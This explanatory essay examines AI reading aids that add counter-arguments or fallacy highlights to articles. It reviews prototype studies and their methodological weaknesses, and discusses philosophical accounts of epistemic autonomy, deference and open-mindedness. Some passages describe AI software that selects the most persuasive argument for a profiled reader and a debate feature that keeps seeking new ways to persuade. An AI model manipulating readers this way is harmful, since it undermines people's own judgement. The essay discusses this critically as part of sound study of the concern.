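# AI Reading Aids, Counter-Arguments and Belief: Effects on Epistemic Autonomy and Polarisation

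## What an AI reading aid with counter-arguments does

An AI reading aid is software that uses a language model to add something to a text while a person reads it, such as a summary, a question or a rebuttal. Some present arguments against the text. For example, when a person opens an opinion article on corporate tax, the program might highlight the main claims in yellow and show a short argument against each one beside it, in a column on the right. The reader can open the full rebuttal, ignore it or dispute it. The Los Angeles Times has tried something similar on its opinion pages with a feature called "Insights", and researchers have built several prototypes.

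Developers of these tools usually hope that readers will form better beliefs, or that opposed camps will move closer together. "Better" can mean that a reader ends up with a different opinion, a more moderate opinion, a truer belief, or a belief they have reasoned out for themselves, and any of these can happen without the others. A slick rebuttal can lead a reader to drop a correct view for a less accurate one. Giving up a firm view for a moderate one is an improvement only if the evidence really is mixed. Whether readers have reasoned out a belief for themselves matters for their epistemic autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own beliefs, and is probably the hardest of the four outcomes to measure.

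### The forms the help takes

A rebuttal in the margin ties the argument most closely to the text. It gives the reader a structured counter-argument, which shows the specific claim it answers and the grounds for disagreeing. *ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) describes a prototype of the same name that uses this form. The older remedy was to send people to a second article from the other side, but many readers will not make the effort, and the first article has already influenced those who do.

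A reading aid can also show comments from several simulated peers beside the text. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), junior researchers read academic papers with comments from either one simulated peer or several. Those with one peer tended to write their own notes on the text after seeing the peer's response, while those with several spent their effort comparing the peers' views and wrote less about the paper itself.

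Tools that list other views start from a question instead of a text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine*, built a search engine that sorts news articles by the answer they give to a controversial question, such as whether masks should be mandatory. Ten people compared it with Google on 30 such questions. In 74 per cent of their 300 votes they judged the new layout more comprehensive, and in 63 per cent they preferred it overall. Both systems displayed the same ten articles for each question, so the new layout seemed more comprehensive without showing any more articles. A few participants found the results more biased when each article was labelled with its side. Chen and colleagues left for later work the question of whether the layout shifts anyone's prior beliefs. Chua (2026), in *Politeness Man*, built a more playful demonstration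 over a lunch break that strips the insults out of a social media thread and reports the best arguments and counter-arguments in neutral prose.

In a staged debate, the software writes both sides. Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* lists "Debate" among the spoken formats the product can make from a user's own documents. According to Android Authority's *NotebookLM can now argue with itself over your notes* (2025), the format dates from September 2025, when the product was still called NotebookLM. A debate is a two-sided presentation, which gives the cases for and against together, whereas a one-sided presentation gives only the case against. The user has to trust the software to make both sides equally strong, or as strong as they deserve.

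A chatbot that argues back differs from all of these because it responds to the reader's argument rather than the author's. In *The Disagreement Lab*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) chose Civil Disco for the first of a series of public trials. Civil Disco lets users practise debating a contested issue with an AI partner, coaches them on how they argue, and then connects them with a real person who disagrees. The organisers also want to know where such tools fail, for instance by producing artificial agreement.

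The last form, highlighting of misleading rhetoric, challenges an author's reasoning rather than the conclusion. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Skeptik*, describe a browser extension that underlines sentences in news articles that may contain a fallacy, names the fallacy and explains why it may apply. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, built one for forum comments that also suggests searches and poses questions, and is designed not to give verdicts on what is true. Bad reasoning can still lead to a true conclusion, but three of the 18 people who tried Iffy-Or-Not said that they had fallen into treating a comment as false because it contained a fallacy.

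The highlights can be doubtful. In an Economist article about changes to the Iowa caucuses, the local meetings where American party members choose candidates, Skeptik marked a passage about the failure of the reporting app in 2020 as a red herring. But the old system's failure is clearly relevant to an article on why a party is changing how it votes. The 50 people who tested Skeptik gave it around 4 out of 5 on most scales, but these ratings covered its usability and how much they felt it helped them. Fan and colleagues did not measure what they believed before or after using it.

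Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines tools of this sort running across the whole internet. It proposes five, under the heading of collective epistemics, meaning how a society shares information and works out what to trust:

- context notes on any misleading page, which appear only when a large consensus of readers would find them helpful;
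- highlighting of manipulative or unsupported sentences, for readers and for writers;
- track records that show how reliable a public figure's past statements have proved;
- tests of AI systems for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user);
- tracing of any claim back to the evidence it came from.

The proposal assumes that a person reads about 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page. If the software calls a language model five times per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour of reading takes three million tokens. Forethought estimated that this would cost between one dollar and hundreds of dollars. A context note on a single social media post would cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial once thousands of people see it. Annotations shared by many readers are therefore cheaper per reader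 than annotations generated separately for each one.

Demand may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The tools do the most good if many people use them, but most people will not go looking for them. Forethought expects the main benefit to come from writers, who would have less reason to mislead if readers could spot it immediately. Nobody has tested these proposals at scale. Forethought calls them "early sketches" and acknowledges that AI could also make matters much worse.

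### ArguMentor, step by step

Pitre and Luther began with a survey of 21 people, mostly young and educated news readers. Many said that their attention drifted in long opinion pieces, and a few admitted that they sometimes avoided articles from the other side. They rated possible features out of 5, giving 4.33 to highlighting the main arguments, 4.24 to counter-arguments and 4.19 to debating with the software. A comparison of what the left and the right would say came joint last, at 3.71.

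The program first has to find the article's claims and return each one word for word, so that ordinary text-matching code can locate and highlight it. An off-the-shelf language model did this badly, so Pitre and Luther gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, extra training on examples from an existing collection of claims. If the model misses a claim, it gets no highlight or rebuttal, and the reader can't tell it from a sentence that the model checked and cleared.

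The program then sends the list of claims to GPT-3.5 with a few sample counter-arguments and prompts it to write one against each claim. The model relies on its training data and does not look anything up at this stage, so the results can be vague when a claim concerns a recent event. Because the system writes a rebuttal to every claim, it also writes them for true claims, and the column on the right looks much the same whether a claim is true or false.

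The display shows the article on the left and short versions of the counter-arguments on the right, each with a button to expand it. Another button fetches background on the issue from a web search. The program does not simply summarise the article, since a summary would carry over the article's slant. When the reader selects text, the program defines a single word or adds context to a longer passage.

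Two further features require more input from the reader. The question-answering feature converts the reader's question and the article into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, finds the passages nearest to the question, and has the model answer from those, which makes invented answers less likely. In the debate feature, DebateMe, the reader types an argument and the model takes the other side, under instructions to be as brief and persuasive as possible. If the reader presses "thumbs down", the model looks for another way to persuade, whereas the margin column only offers reasons that the reader can take or leave. This persistence is in tension with the system's stated purpose, which is to give people quick access to several viewpoints and not necessarily to change their opinions.

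Readers spent less than 10 per cent of their time on the question-answering and debate features, although survey respondents had rated debating the software at 4.19. They spent most of their time on the claims and rebuttals.

### What 24 readers showed

The main test had 24 participants. Each read without the aid first, then read different material with it. They answered 60 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly in the first round and 78 per cent in the second. Experts also compared the counter-arguments that participants wrote in the two rounds. The experts were unanimous in 35 of 48 judgements, and in about 25 of those (71 per cent) they preferred the counter-arguments from the second round.

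All the readers did the unaided round first, so by the aided round they knew they would be asked to reason about the article and argue against it, and knowing that changes how a person reads. Some of the 18-point gain, perhaps most of it, may come from practice. Tiredness could equally have lowered the second score and hidden a larger benefit. The design cannot separate these effects from the effect of the aid. The usual solution is to have half the participants start with the aid. A reasonable objection is that someone who has just watched software pick out claims may carry the habit over to the unaided article, but in that case it would be better to use two separate groups of readers.

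Pitre and Luther also made a smaller statistical error. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that the two sets of scores come from different people, but the same 24 people supplied both. This kind of error usually makes a significant result less likely, so it is not the main reason for doubt.

Even if the gain is real, we can infer little about belief from it. The readers had just seen model-written counter-arguments when they wrote their own, so the experts may partly have been grading the model's work. An earlier draft of the paper reports that readers listed several times as many counter-arguments after using the system on political articles. It presents this partly as evidence that highlighting helps memory, which seems right. But a reader can remember a bad rebuttal as easily as a good one, and a practised debater can list ten objections to a claim without believing it any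 less.

The final version contains no measure of attitudes. The earlier draft includes one, taken from 24 readers who all held at least a master's degree. Their views shifted detectably on social media (p = 0.03) and remote work (p = 0.02), but not on corporate tax, the minimum wage, violent protest or identity politics. Neither shift would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running six tests. Even if both did, they would show only that readers changed their opinions on questions where it is hard to say which answer is true.

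### What a stronger test needs

A control group is a set of people who go through the same procedure without the thing being tested. If researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups should be about equal in practice, mood and prior knowledge, so a difference at the end suggests that the aid had an effect. Giving the control group the bare article lets researchers measure the effect of the whole aid. To measure only what the rebuttals add, they can instead give the control group the article with highlighting but no rebuttals.

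Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated record of their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. ArguMentor's drafts report numbers of claims, counter-arguments and words, arguments per minute, and changes of view. With that many measures, at least one is likely to go up, so a result is stronger evidence if the team named its measure in advance.

The third term is effect size, usually written d, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and readers with rebuttals end up 5 points away from the control group, then d = 5/25 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A study with 12 people in each group would reliably detect only effects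 of about 1.2 or larger, which is very large for a political attitude. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with the same reliability takes about 400 people in each group.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that these aids broaden readers' views. People who read only their own side would see objections they would never have looked for, when those objections are relevant, and come to understand the case against their views. Several users of Iffy-Or-Not described something like this, and one said that its questions helped them to "see things from different angles".

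The rival prediction is that the aids entrench readers' views, and some comments from the same 18 people fit it. One worried that users would look only at the highlighted parts, assume that everything else was accurate and "stop thinking for themselves". *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) also acknowledges that AI notes beside a text could hinder readers or help them.

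Inoculation theory gives a more specific reason to take entrenchment seriously. It holds that exposure to a weak form of a persuasive argument makes people more resistant to a strong one later. Skeptik's design draws on this theory because Fan and colleagues want readers to resist misinformation. But a weak rebuttal of a view the reader already holds also exposes them to a weak form of the other side's case. Pitre and Luther suggest that even a poor counter-argument helps, because it prompts the reader to think of a better one. Inoculation theory predicts that the reader may instead conclude that the other side has no better argument.

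The other reason is that a margin rebuttal responds to the article, regardless of who is reading it. It challenges a reader who agrees with the article, but gives a reader who already opposed it more arguments for their existing view. The same software could broaden the first reader's views and entrench the second's, and an average over both might show no effect.

If readers' views do harden, the damage could take any of three forms that researchers call polarisation. Belief polarisation occurs when people who disagree move further apart after receiving the same information. For example, a supporter and an opponent of a higher minimum wage might read the same article and rebuttals and each become surer of their view. Group polarisation occurs when members of a like-minded group hold a more extreme view after discussion than before it. Six colleagues who mildly favour remote work might discuss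 an article about it and end up strongly in favour. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement with them. After a month of seeing the other side's articles underlined for fallacies, a reader might conclude that the people who write them are dishonest but keep the same opinion on every policy discussed, so an experiment that measured only policy opinions would find no effect.

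## What epistemic autonomy is

Philosophers disagree about what epistemic autonomy, or governing one's own beliefs, requires. People learn most of what they know about medicine, history or distant places from others, so if autonomy means finding things out alone, nobody has much of it. A definition that allows relying on other people presumably allows relying on software too, and it needs some way to tell good reliance from bad.

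### Relying on oneself

Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, trace the ideal of self-reliance to Descartes, Locke and Kant. They quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks that a human being who "takes no one else's word for anything" would have to be paranoid, mentally limited or deeply incoherent. John Hardwig, whom they also quote, expected that his own beliefs would end up crude and unreliable if he relied only on himself. People have limited time and ability, so they can verify very little on their own.

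On Sandy Goldberg's less demanding account, autonomous people decide on the basis of reasons that they have, whose significance they appreciate, and whose relevance they could explain if asked. Those reasons can come from other people. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, accordingly contrasts autonomous deliberation with mere deference, which is believing something solely because another person says so. He borrows Nathan King's slogan that autonomy requires "thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves".

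By this standard, a structured counter-argument does more for autonomy than a verdict because it gives the reader what philosophers call first-order reasons, meaning evidence about the question itself rather than about whom to trust. If an aid only labels a sentence "false", the reader has nothing to evaluate except the label.

### Responding to reasons, including reasons to trust

Few readers can weigh the reasons for and against a claim directly on more than a handful of subjects. On Thomas Scanlon's 1972 account, autonomous people may rely on others' judgement, but they must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking that judgement likely to be correct, and they must weigh it against contrary evidence. For example, a patient who can't interpret a scan may still know that the radiologist trained for years, has no stake in the answer and agrees with a colleague.

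Robert Roberts and Jay Wood go further and want people to understand their guiding traditions and authorities well enough to improvise within them. Neil Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, objects that almost nobody meets this condition. For example, religious believers who know that their doctrine describes an all-knowing God still tend to picture one who finishes one task before starting the next. And people who did understand a field that deeply would hardly need guidance in it. Levy points out that Roberts and Wood themselves fall back on a weaker condition, which requires only that people see why a source has authority and accept it for that reason.

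That seems about as much as one can reasonably ask, though it leaves open how much the reader must be able to put into words. Scanlon's wording suggests that the reader needs a fairly explicit defence, whereas Levy thinks people can respond intelligently to signs of expertise without one.

### Autonomy by degrees

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, find a place for both ideas. They reject epistemic egoism, a family of views that privileges one's own faculties over other people's, and treat autonomy as a cluster of four typical features. A person can have more or less of each:

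- Figuring things out yourself, as when a reader works out why a higher minimum wage might reduce hiring.
- Trusting others with good reason, as when the reader accepts an economist's figure because other economists have checked it.
- Forming beliefs without bypassing your own cognitive competences. An implant that installed a belief would bypass them completely, and a slogan that sticks through sheer repetition does so in part.
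- Believing conscientiously, which roughly means taking care to get the answer right.

The philosopher J. Adam Carter makes something like the third feature a condition of knowledge. According to Tweedt's review of *Autonomous Knowledge*, Carter holds that a person's knowledge must come about through that person, not through compulsion by an external device.

Treating epistemic autonomy as a matter of degree suits reading, because someone might work through two rebuttals and take a third on trust. But a graded account needs weights for the features of autonomy, or at least a minimum for each, to say whether a reader who figures out a great deal and trusts nobody is more autonomous than one who figures out little but chooses sources well.

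### What to keep apart from it

Accuracy is the easiest to separate from epistemic autonomy. People who copy a good fact-checker will probably hold more true beliefs than people who reason for themselves, but some of those who copy may not know why the fact-checker deserves their trust.

Epistemic agency is more closely related to epistemic autonomy. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) uses the term for the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior, then learns that no scientific evidence supports this. AI could make the belief harder to give up in three ways. A propagandist could use it to target her with racist material. Search engines and social media could surround her with people who share the belief, without anyone intending it. AI tools could also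 make correlations, such as one between skin colour and success in her society, so easy to find that she mistakes them for explanations. In all three cases, Claire remains free to change her mind. Coeckelbergh likens the effect to nudging, which steers people by arranging their options without removing any.

A rebuttal in the margin might help Claire leave her bubble, but it could worsen the problem with correlations if it gave her only statistics. Some philosophers regard autonomy as central to agency, but a person can have plenty of control over their beliefs and use it badly. Claire might leave her old circle, have access to every source, and still adopt the views of the first confident stranger she meets. She would have exercised her agency but shown little autonomy, because she had no good reason to trust the stranger.

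Open-mindedness is a willingness to take other views seriously. Matheson lists it among the traits that thinking for oneself can build, so he evidently regards the two as distinct. A reader who opens every rebuttal and agrees with each in turn is too open-minded, while a doctor who skips a tenth pamphlet on miracle cures is right to be less open. The number of rebuttals people open is therefore a poor measure of autonomy.

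The feeling of having decided for oneself may be the most misleading sign of epistemic autonomy, because it is so easy to record in surveys. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while they become dependent on a tool. Levy discusses a related finding, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand things they cannot explain when asked. The conference paper *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026) identifies one way that conversation with a language model could produce this feeling of having decided for oneself. The model puts a half-formed thought into good prose, and the user accepts the wording too early as what they really wanted to say. This can develop into belief offloading, in which an AI system settles a belief that the person then holds as their own.

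### Four readers

Bracker and van Woudenberg imagine Agnes, who uses the writing tool Grammarly at age nine and again as a professional editor. They judge her autonomy to be minimal as a child and high as an editor, although the software is the same. The editor knows the rules of grammar, when good writers break them, and something about how such tools go wrong. She can therefore reject a suggestion for a reason, while the child can only accept or ignore it. A view of autonomy as strict self-reliance can't explain this difference, because it implies that both lose autonomy whenever they take the tool's word.

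However, if a teacher told the child that the tool is usually right about spelling, she has a decent reason to trust it, and her belief that "accommodate" has two m's may be as autonomous as most of what nine-year-olds know. The word "minimal" fits better when the tool rewrites her sentences. Most adults resemble the child on some subjects and the editor on others. An accountant might read one article about corporate tax and the next about vaccines, so an aid's average effect on autonomy across many subjects would hide much of the variation between them.

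People who edit an AI's work can lose the knowledge they need to do it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites financial professionals who reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided.

A reader may accept a sound rebuttal without understanding it. Suppose a columnist writes that a higher minimum wage eliminated thousands of jobs in a city, and the aid replies that the study behind the figure left out firms with several branches, which does undermine the figure. The reader doesn't understand the point about the sample but drops the belief anyway. The new view is not autonomous by Goldberg's standard. Whether it is autonomous by Scanlon's depends on why the reader trusts the aid. Readers have a reason to trust it if they have looked into its earlier rebuttals and found that they held up, but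 not if they give way because the reply looks expert.

ArguMentor writes a rebuttal to every claim it detects, so the presence of a rebuttal is not evidence against the claim. Buijsman and colleagues note more generally that AI systems rarely show warning signs when they fail. A radiologist who sees that a patient hasn't held their breath knows the scan will be inaccurate, but the user of a language model often has no such sign.

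Even well-founded trust has a drawback. Matheson gives the example of Bill, who believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that a certain set of studies was seriously flawed. Because he never learned what evidence his source had, he can't tell whether the news affects his belief. The minimum-wage reader would have the same problem if someone published a new study of firms with several branches.

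The third reader follows every step of an argument that software selected to persuade them. Suppose the software has twenty arguments against the columnist and a profile of this reader, and displays the one most likely to work. The argument is valid, and the reader checks it and changes their mind. This meets all of Goldberg's conditions. Yet if its operator had instructed it differently, the software might have used the same method to persuade the same reader of the opposite view.

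In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, David Enoch (2023) argues that autonomy includes both sovereignty, or having the last word, and non-alienation, or living by one's own deep commitments. Employees who stay in a pension scheme because it is the default may have both, since they could have opted out and did want to save. But Enoch argues that the nudge breaks the proper connection between the two, because the employees' own judgement doesn't explain why the result suits them. Something similar may be true of the reader. They had the last word, and the new belief may meet their own standards of evidence, but if it does, that is largely because of what the tool picked.

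Columnists and barristers also select arguments to persuade, and people allow for this when they know about it. Selection by software does more damage to autonomy when the software hides it or targets the reader's weaknesses. ArguMentor's debate feature is persistent, but only in debates the reader chose to start.

The last reader switches the aid off, ignores the health authorities too, reads a dozen vaccine studies and reaches a false conclusion. On the graded account, this reader has figured out a lot but has done badly at trusting others with good reason, and perhaps at conscientiousness. If autonomy were just self-reliance, the same reader would be fully autonomous. The false conclusion doesn't lower the assessment, because the reader would have governed their beliefs no better if they had misread two studies in ways that cancelled out and led them to the truth. Levy (2022) argues in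 *Do your own research!* that lay research on expert topics tends to undermine knowledge but can increase understanding. He recommends exploring instead, which here would mean reading the studies to see how the field works, without treating one's own conclusion as the answer.

### Enoch's doubt

In a draft that he circulated with the nudging paper, Enoch doubts that epistemic autonomy has value, at least as a reason for believing anything. If your mother would choose a better romantic partner for you than you would, it can still make sense to choose for yourself and accept a somewhat worse match. But suppose that a proof of a formula looks valid to you, and a colleague whom you know to be far more reliable at mathematics says that the formula isn't a theorem. If you keep your own view for the sake of thinking for yourself, you believe that the formula is a theorem while also believing that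 it probably isn't.

Enoch compares this to judging a liquid's temperature with a finger when a better thermometer is at hand. He writes that "epistemic autonomy does not seem to be a thing."

Enoch offers several partial explanations of the contrast. Wanting to think for yourself is a good consideration in choosing a partner, but it isn't evidence about the formula. Partners can also be good in many ways that don't fit on one scale, which leaves room for the chooser's own preferences, while a belief has little to recommend it apart from being true. Enoch allows one possible exception, which is that people may reasonably differ over how much risk of error to accept in return for believing more truths, and a personal style might have a place there.

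Enoch's doubt concerns one belief at a time, and he agrees that a life without any thinking for oneself would be poorer. He also sets aside the fear of deferring to the powerful, because his question is about deferring to the reliable. That fear is easier to set aside with a colleague in the mathematics department than with an AI reading aid, because a company that supplies rebuttals to millions of readers has power over what they believe whether or not the rebuttals are reliable.

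Matheson's answer, published the year before, is to believe the expert and also think the question through yourself. His example is Dana, a logic student who believes on her professor's authority that a certain rule preserves truth. One night she works through it and sees why. Her belief was already true and justified, but now she also has understanding, which she couldn't have gained just by being told. Thinking a question through can help even when it doesn't lead to understanding. Carl tries to follow the statistics in climate science and can't, so he goes on believing the scientists, but he comes away with a better grasp of the debate and perhaps a humbler view of his own abilities.

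This doesn't undermine Enoch's main point. Matheson agrees that novices aren't justified in believing their own conclusions when those conflict with expert opinion. He adds a separate goal for thinking, which a reading aid could serve without encouraging anyone to overrule the experts.

Enoch reaches a similar view, suggesting that autonomy may be what Jon Elster called an essential by-product, a state like sleep or spontaneity that people reach only while aiming at something else. People who pursue the truth with their own resources may become autonomous along the way, but refusing a better source in order to be autonomous achieves nothing. If so, an aid that makes readers curious about whether the columnist's jobs figure is right has a better chance of fostering autonomy than one that urges them to "decide for yourself", which makes autonomy itself the aim.

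### Levy's defence of relying on others

In his 2023 paper, Levy proposes dropping the word "autonomy". He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". When visitors object, the philosophers explain that it means refusing to listen only when the person and the moment call for it, and that it usually requires listening respectfully. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name for a virtue that people mostly exercise by thinking with others. He also thinks the name lends respectability to conspiracy theorists who tell people to do their own research. He prefers "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly, who believes people need both intellectual autonomy and intellectual interdependence.

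In Levy's account, people who depend on others for knowledge still judge what they hear by asking whether the speaker is competent, whether other experts agree and whether the claim is plausible. They need others even to learn that a question is still open. For example, a layperson can learn only from scientists that nobody knows whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, Levy adds the example of the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped members starved in a region that the local Netsilik people considered rich in resources.

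Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, reply that Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* makes it too easy for deference to count as rational. The book implies that creationists who trust their own community's authorities may be believing rationally. But creationists know that many other people disagree, and they need some reason to trust only their own side. Simpson and Handfield also use one of Levy's favourite examples against him. Colonial explorers who ignored indigenous advice about food relied on other people all the time, for navigation among other things, but refused to rely on outsiders.

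In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) denies that he ever defended uncritical deference. He thinks people with bad beliefs typically misjudge who is reliable, often through no fault of their own, and then respond sensibly to what they hear from the sources they trust. He argues that non-experts who think they have caught the experts in a mistake should usually suspect that the mistake is their own, and should find another expert before concluding otherwise. He reserves dissent for the narrow area where a person has real expertise.

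This is a reasonable defence of relying on people, but it applies less well to software. Levy holds that people become sensitive to signs of reliability in the normal course of growing up. That is plausible for human speakers, whose hesitations, reputations and motives listeners learn to read. But a language model can write a bad rebuttal in the same assured prose as a good one. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which users relied on AI either too much or too little, given its accuracy.

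Deferring to experts about values raises a further difficulty. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, the page of a project that Levy leads with Carter, contrasts accepting an expert's view that vaccines are safe with accepting an expert's view that individual welfare should come second to the community's, where deference seems much more questionable. Opinion articles usually mix factual claims with value judgements. An article about the minimum wage, for example, may address both the factual question of whether raising it reduces employment and the value judgement of how many job losses would be acceptable in return for better pay.

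Levy had wanted to drop the word "autonomy", but he has since returned to it. In October 2026 Carter and Levy published *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, which argues that the only epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

### Questions for a reading aid

*Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* breaks autonomy down into abilities that a researcher might test: managing one's own beliefs, defending them against interference, and taking part in joint inquiry. For an AI reading aid, the accounts and cases above suggest some more specific questions:

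- With the aid switched off, can readers explain in their own words why a rebuttal succeeds or fails? Repeating the software's phrasing wouldn't count.
- Do they accept sound rebuttals more often than unsound ones? If not, they have no working basis for trust, however confident they feel.
- How does the software choose which arguments to display, and can the reader find out?
- How much does this reader already know about this subject? An aid that suits the editor may leave the child with nothing to do but agree.
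- When new evidence appears, can readers tell whether it bears on what the aid told them?
- Which skills does the reader stop practising? Levy considers the idea that people can safely hand over narrow tasks, such as translating Sanskrit, as long as they keep their general-purpose abilities in use. Judging an argument is about as general-purpose as an ability can be.

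## Whether readers should want counter-arguments

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave what is probably the best-known argument for hearing the other side. His second chapter mainly attacks governments and majorities that silence opinions. A reader who leaves a rebuttal unopened silences nobody, so much of the chapter has no bearing on what that reader should do. But Mill also held that people become wise only by listening to what others can say against them, and this applies to anyone reading an opinion article. His argument runs:

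1. Any belief may be wrong, and people can correct their mistakes only if they let others contest what they think.
2. Many popular beliefs are only part of the truth, and people who disagree often hold some of the rest.
3. Even people whose belief is wholly true hold it badly if they don't know the objections and can't answer them.
4. To know the objections, people must meet them in their strongest form, from opponents who believe them.
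5. So people who want their beliefs to be true, and want to understand them, should seek out objections.

The claim about true beliefs is the least obvious. Mill thought that in morals and politics, three quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists of showing why rival opinions only seem right. Someone who supports a higher minimum wage but has no idea why an economist might oppose it is missing most of the reasons for their own view. As Mill put it, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He also thought that a belief nobody disputes gradually loses its meaning. His example was Christians who sincerely agree that the poor are blessed but live by the customs of their class.

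Mill made an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side" and a student can learn the grounds of a theorem from its proof.

### Whether an AI-written objection is good enough

If the aim is to find a mistake, it hardly matters who wrote the objection. A columnist's jobs figure is unreliable if it comes from a study that left out half the city's employers, whether an economist or a language model points this out. The source matters more when the reader can answer the objection and has to decide how much more to trust the claim. Mill thought people could rely on a belief because the whole world had a standing invitation to disprove it. A rebuttal from one model is a much weaker test, and passing it makes a claim safer only if the model would probably have found any flaw. Mill also warned that people who trust "the world" usually mean their own party, church or class. A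 model trained mostly on one society's writing could likewise miss that society's mistakes.

An AI reading aid could be good at supplying the missing part of a half-truth, but presenting that part as a rebuttal suggests that one of the two claims must be false. A columnist's claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment and the aid's counter-argument that it reduces poverty may both be right. Mill thought that on the great political questions the minority opinion deserved the most encouragement, because it represented neglected interests. A model that reproduces the most common objections in its training data will tend to miss such opinions.

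AI-written objections seem best suited to helping people understand what they already believe. Even a mistaken objection that nobody holds can make readers work out why they disagree with it. Mill regretted that education had lost Socratic questioning and the medieval disputation, and he wished for "some contrivance" to press difficulties on learners as hard as an opponent eager to convert them would. ArguMentor's debate feature, which keeps generating new persuasive arguments, resembles this. But Mill wanted learners to do the mental work of a real controversy, and a reader who only glances at a rebuttal hasn't done it. ArguMentor also generates counter-arguments to claims that have no serious ones.

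Mill's demand for sincere opponents is the hardest for software to meet. He wanted people to hear objections from those "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them". A language model will argue either side on request, so it isn't in earnest in Mill's sense. How much this matters depends on why he wanted sincerity. He was contrasting believers with teachers who state the other side's arguments and then add a refutation, so part of his worry was that people who reject a view tend to present it feebly. Developers can reduce that problem by instructing the model to make the strongest case it can and checking the results. But they can't easily replace the evidence a sincere opponent gives about which considerations persuade people.

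Mill thought that when an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. An AI aid could do this well, but few opinion articles lack opponents. For example, plenty of economists and café owners would argue sincerely about the minimum wage, and an aid could quote them and link to what they wrote. When the aid can't find an objection from a real opponent, a model-written one is a reasonable substitute if it is clearly labelled as such.

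### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Jeremy Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises his book's case against being open to every objection. He counts people as open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to lower their confidence when, after some time with it, they find every step compelling and can't locate a flaw. He argues in three steps that people sometimes shouldn't be:

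1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even when they can't fault an argument against it.
2. When people know something, they should do whatever it gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

A reader who knows that vaccines are safe also knows that an argument to the contrary is misleading, and should disregard it. Being open-minded could lead them to lose that knowledge. A reader who always gives way to arguments they can't refute will abandon a true belief as soon as they meet a clever enough argument against it.

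Much depends on whether people can still know something after meeting a counter-argument they can't fault. They clearly can in extreme cases, such as the ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Fantl extends this to real controversies by arguing that unsurprising evidence is weak evidence, as Gregory Stoutenburg explains in a review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. Two heads in a row do little to suggest that a coin is biased, because fair coins often land that way. Similarly, an amateur's failure to find the flaw in a statistical argument is unsurprising, so it is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

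Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader is 95 per cent sure of a belief, or odds of 19 to 1. If the belief is false, an argument against it will look flawless 95 per cent of the time. If the belief is true, the argument has a flaw, which an amateur will miss 80 per cent of the time and an expert 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, an amateur who finds no flaw has new odds of 19 × 0.80/0.95 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If an expert finds no flaw, the odds fall to 19 × 0.10/0.95 = 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

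Language models strengthen Fantl's point, because they can make a bad argument read like a good one. The more polished misleading rebuttals become, the less a reader should infer from failing to find a flaw. If sound and unsound rebuttals looked exactly alike, failing to find a flaw shouldn't change the reader's belief at all. But if a rebuttal cites a fact the reader can check, the reader no longer has to judge it by how convincing it looks.

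Nathan Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees with Fantl that people can keep their knowledge in such cases, but disagrees about why. He imagines someone reading an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer. The reader can't find the mistake but can still dismiss the article, because they know the expert consensus and who paid for the research. Fantl thinks it is sometimes enough that a claim feels obvious. Ballantyne replies that such a feeling is reliable only when plenty of relevant evidence has trained it, and an amateur hasn't had that training on a technical subject. He adds that amateurs should be uncomfortable with a rule that lets them stay confident only because they never put in the work. He also suggests that if an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become somewhat less confident, perhaps the amateur should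 too. Fantl answers that the amateur could just as well suppose that an expert would spot the flaw.

Ballantyne's explanation is more useful to readers because it gives them something to look up. An aid could help by showing the state of expert opinion next to the rebuttal.

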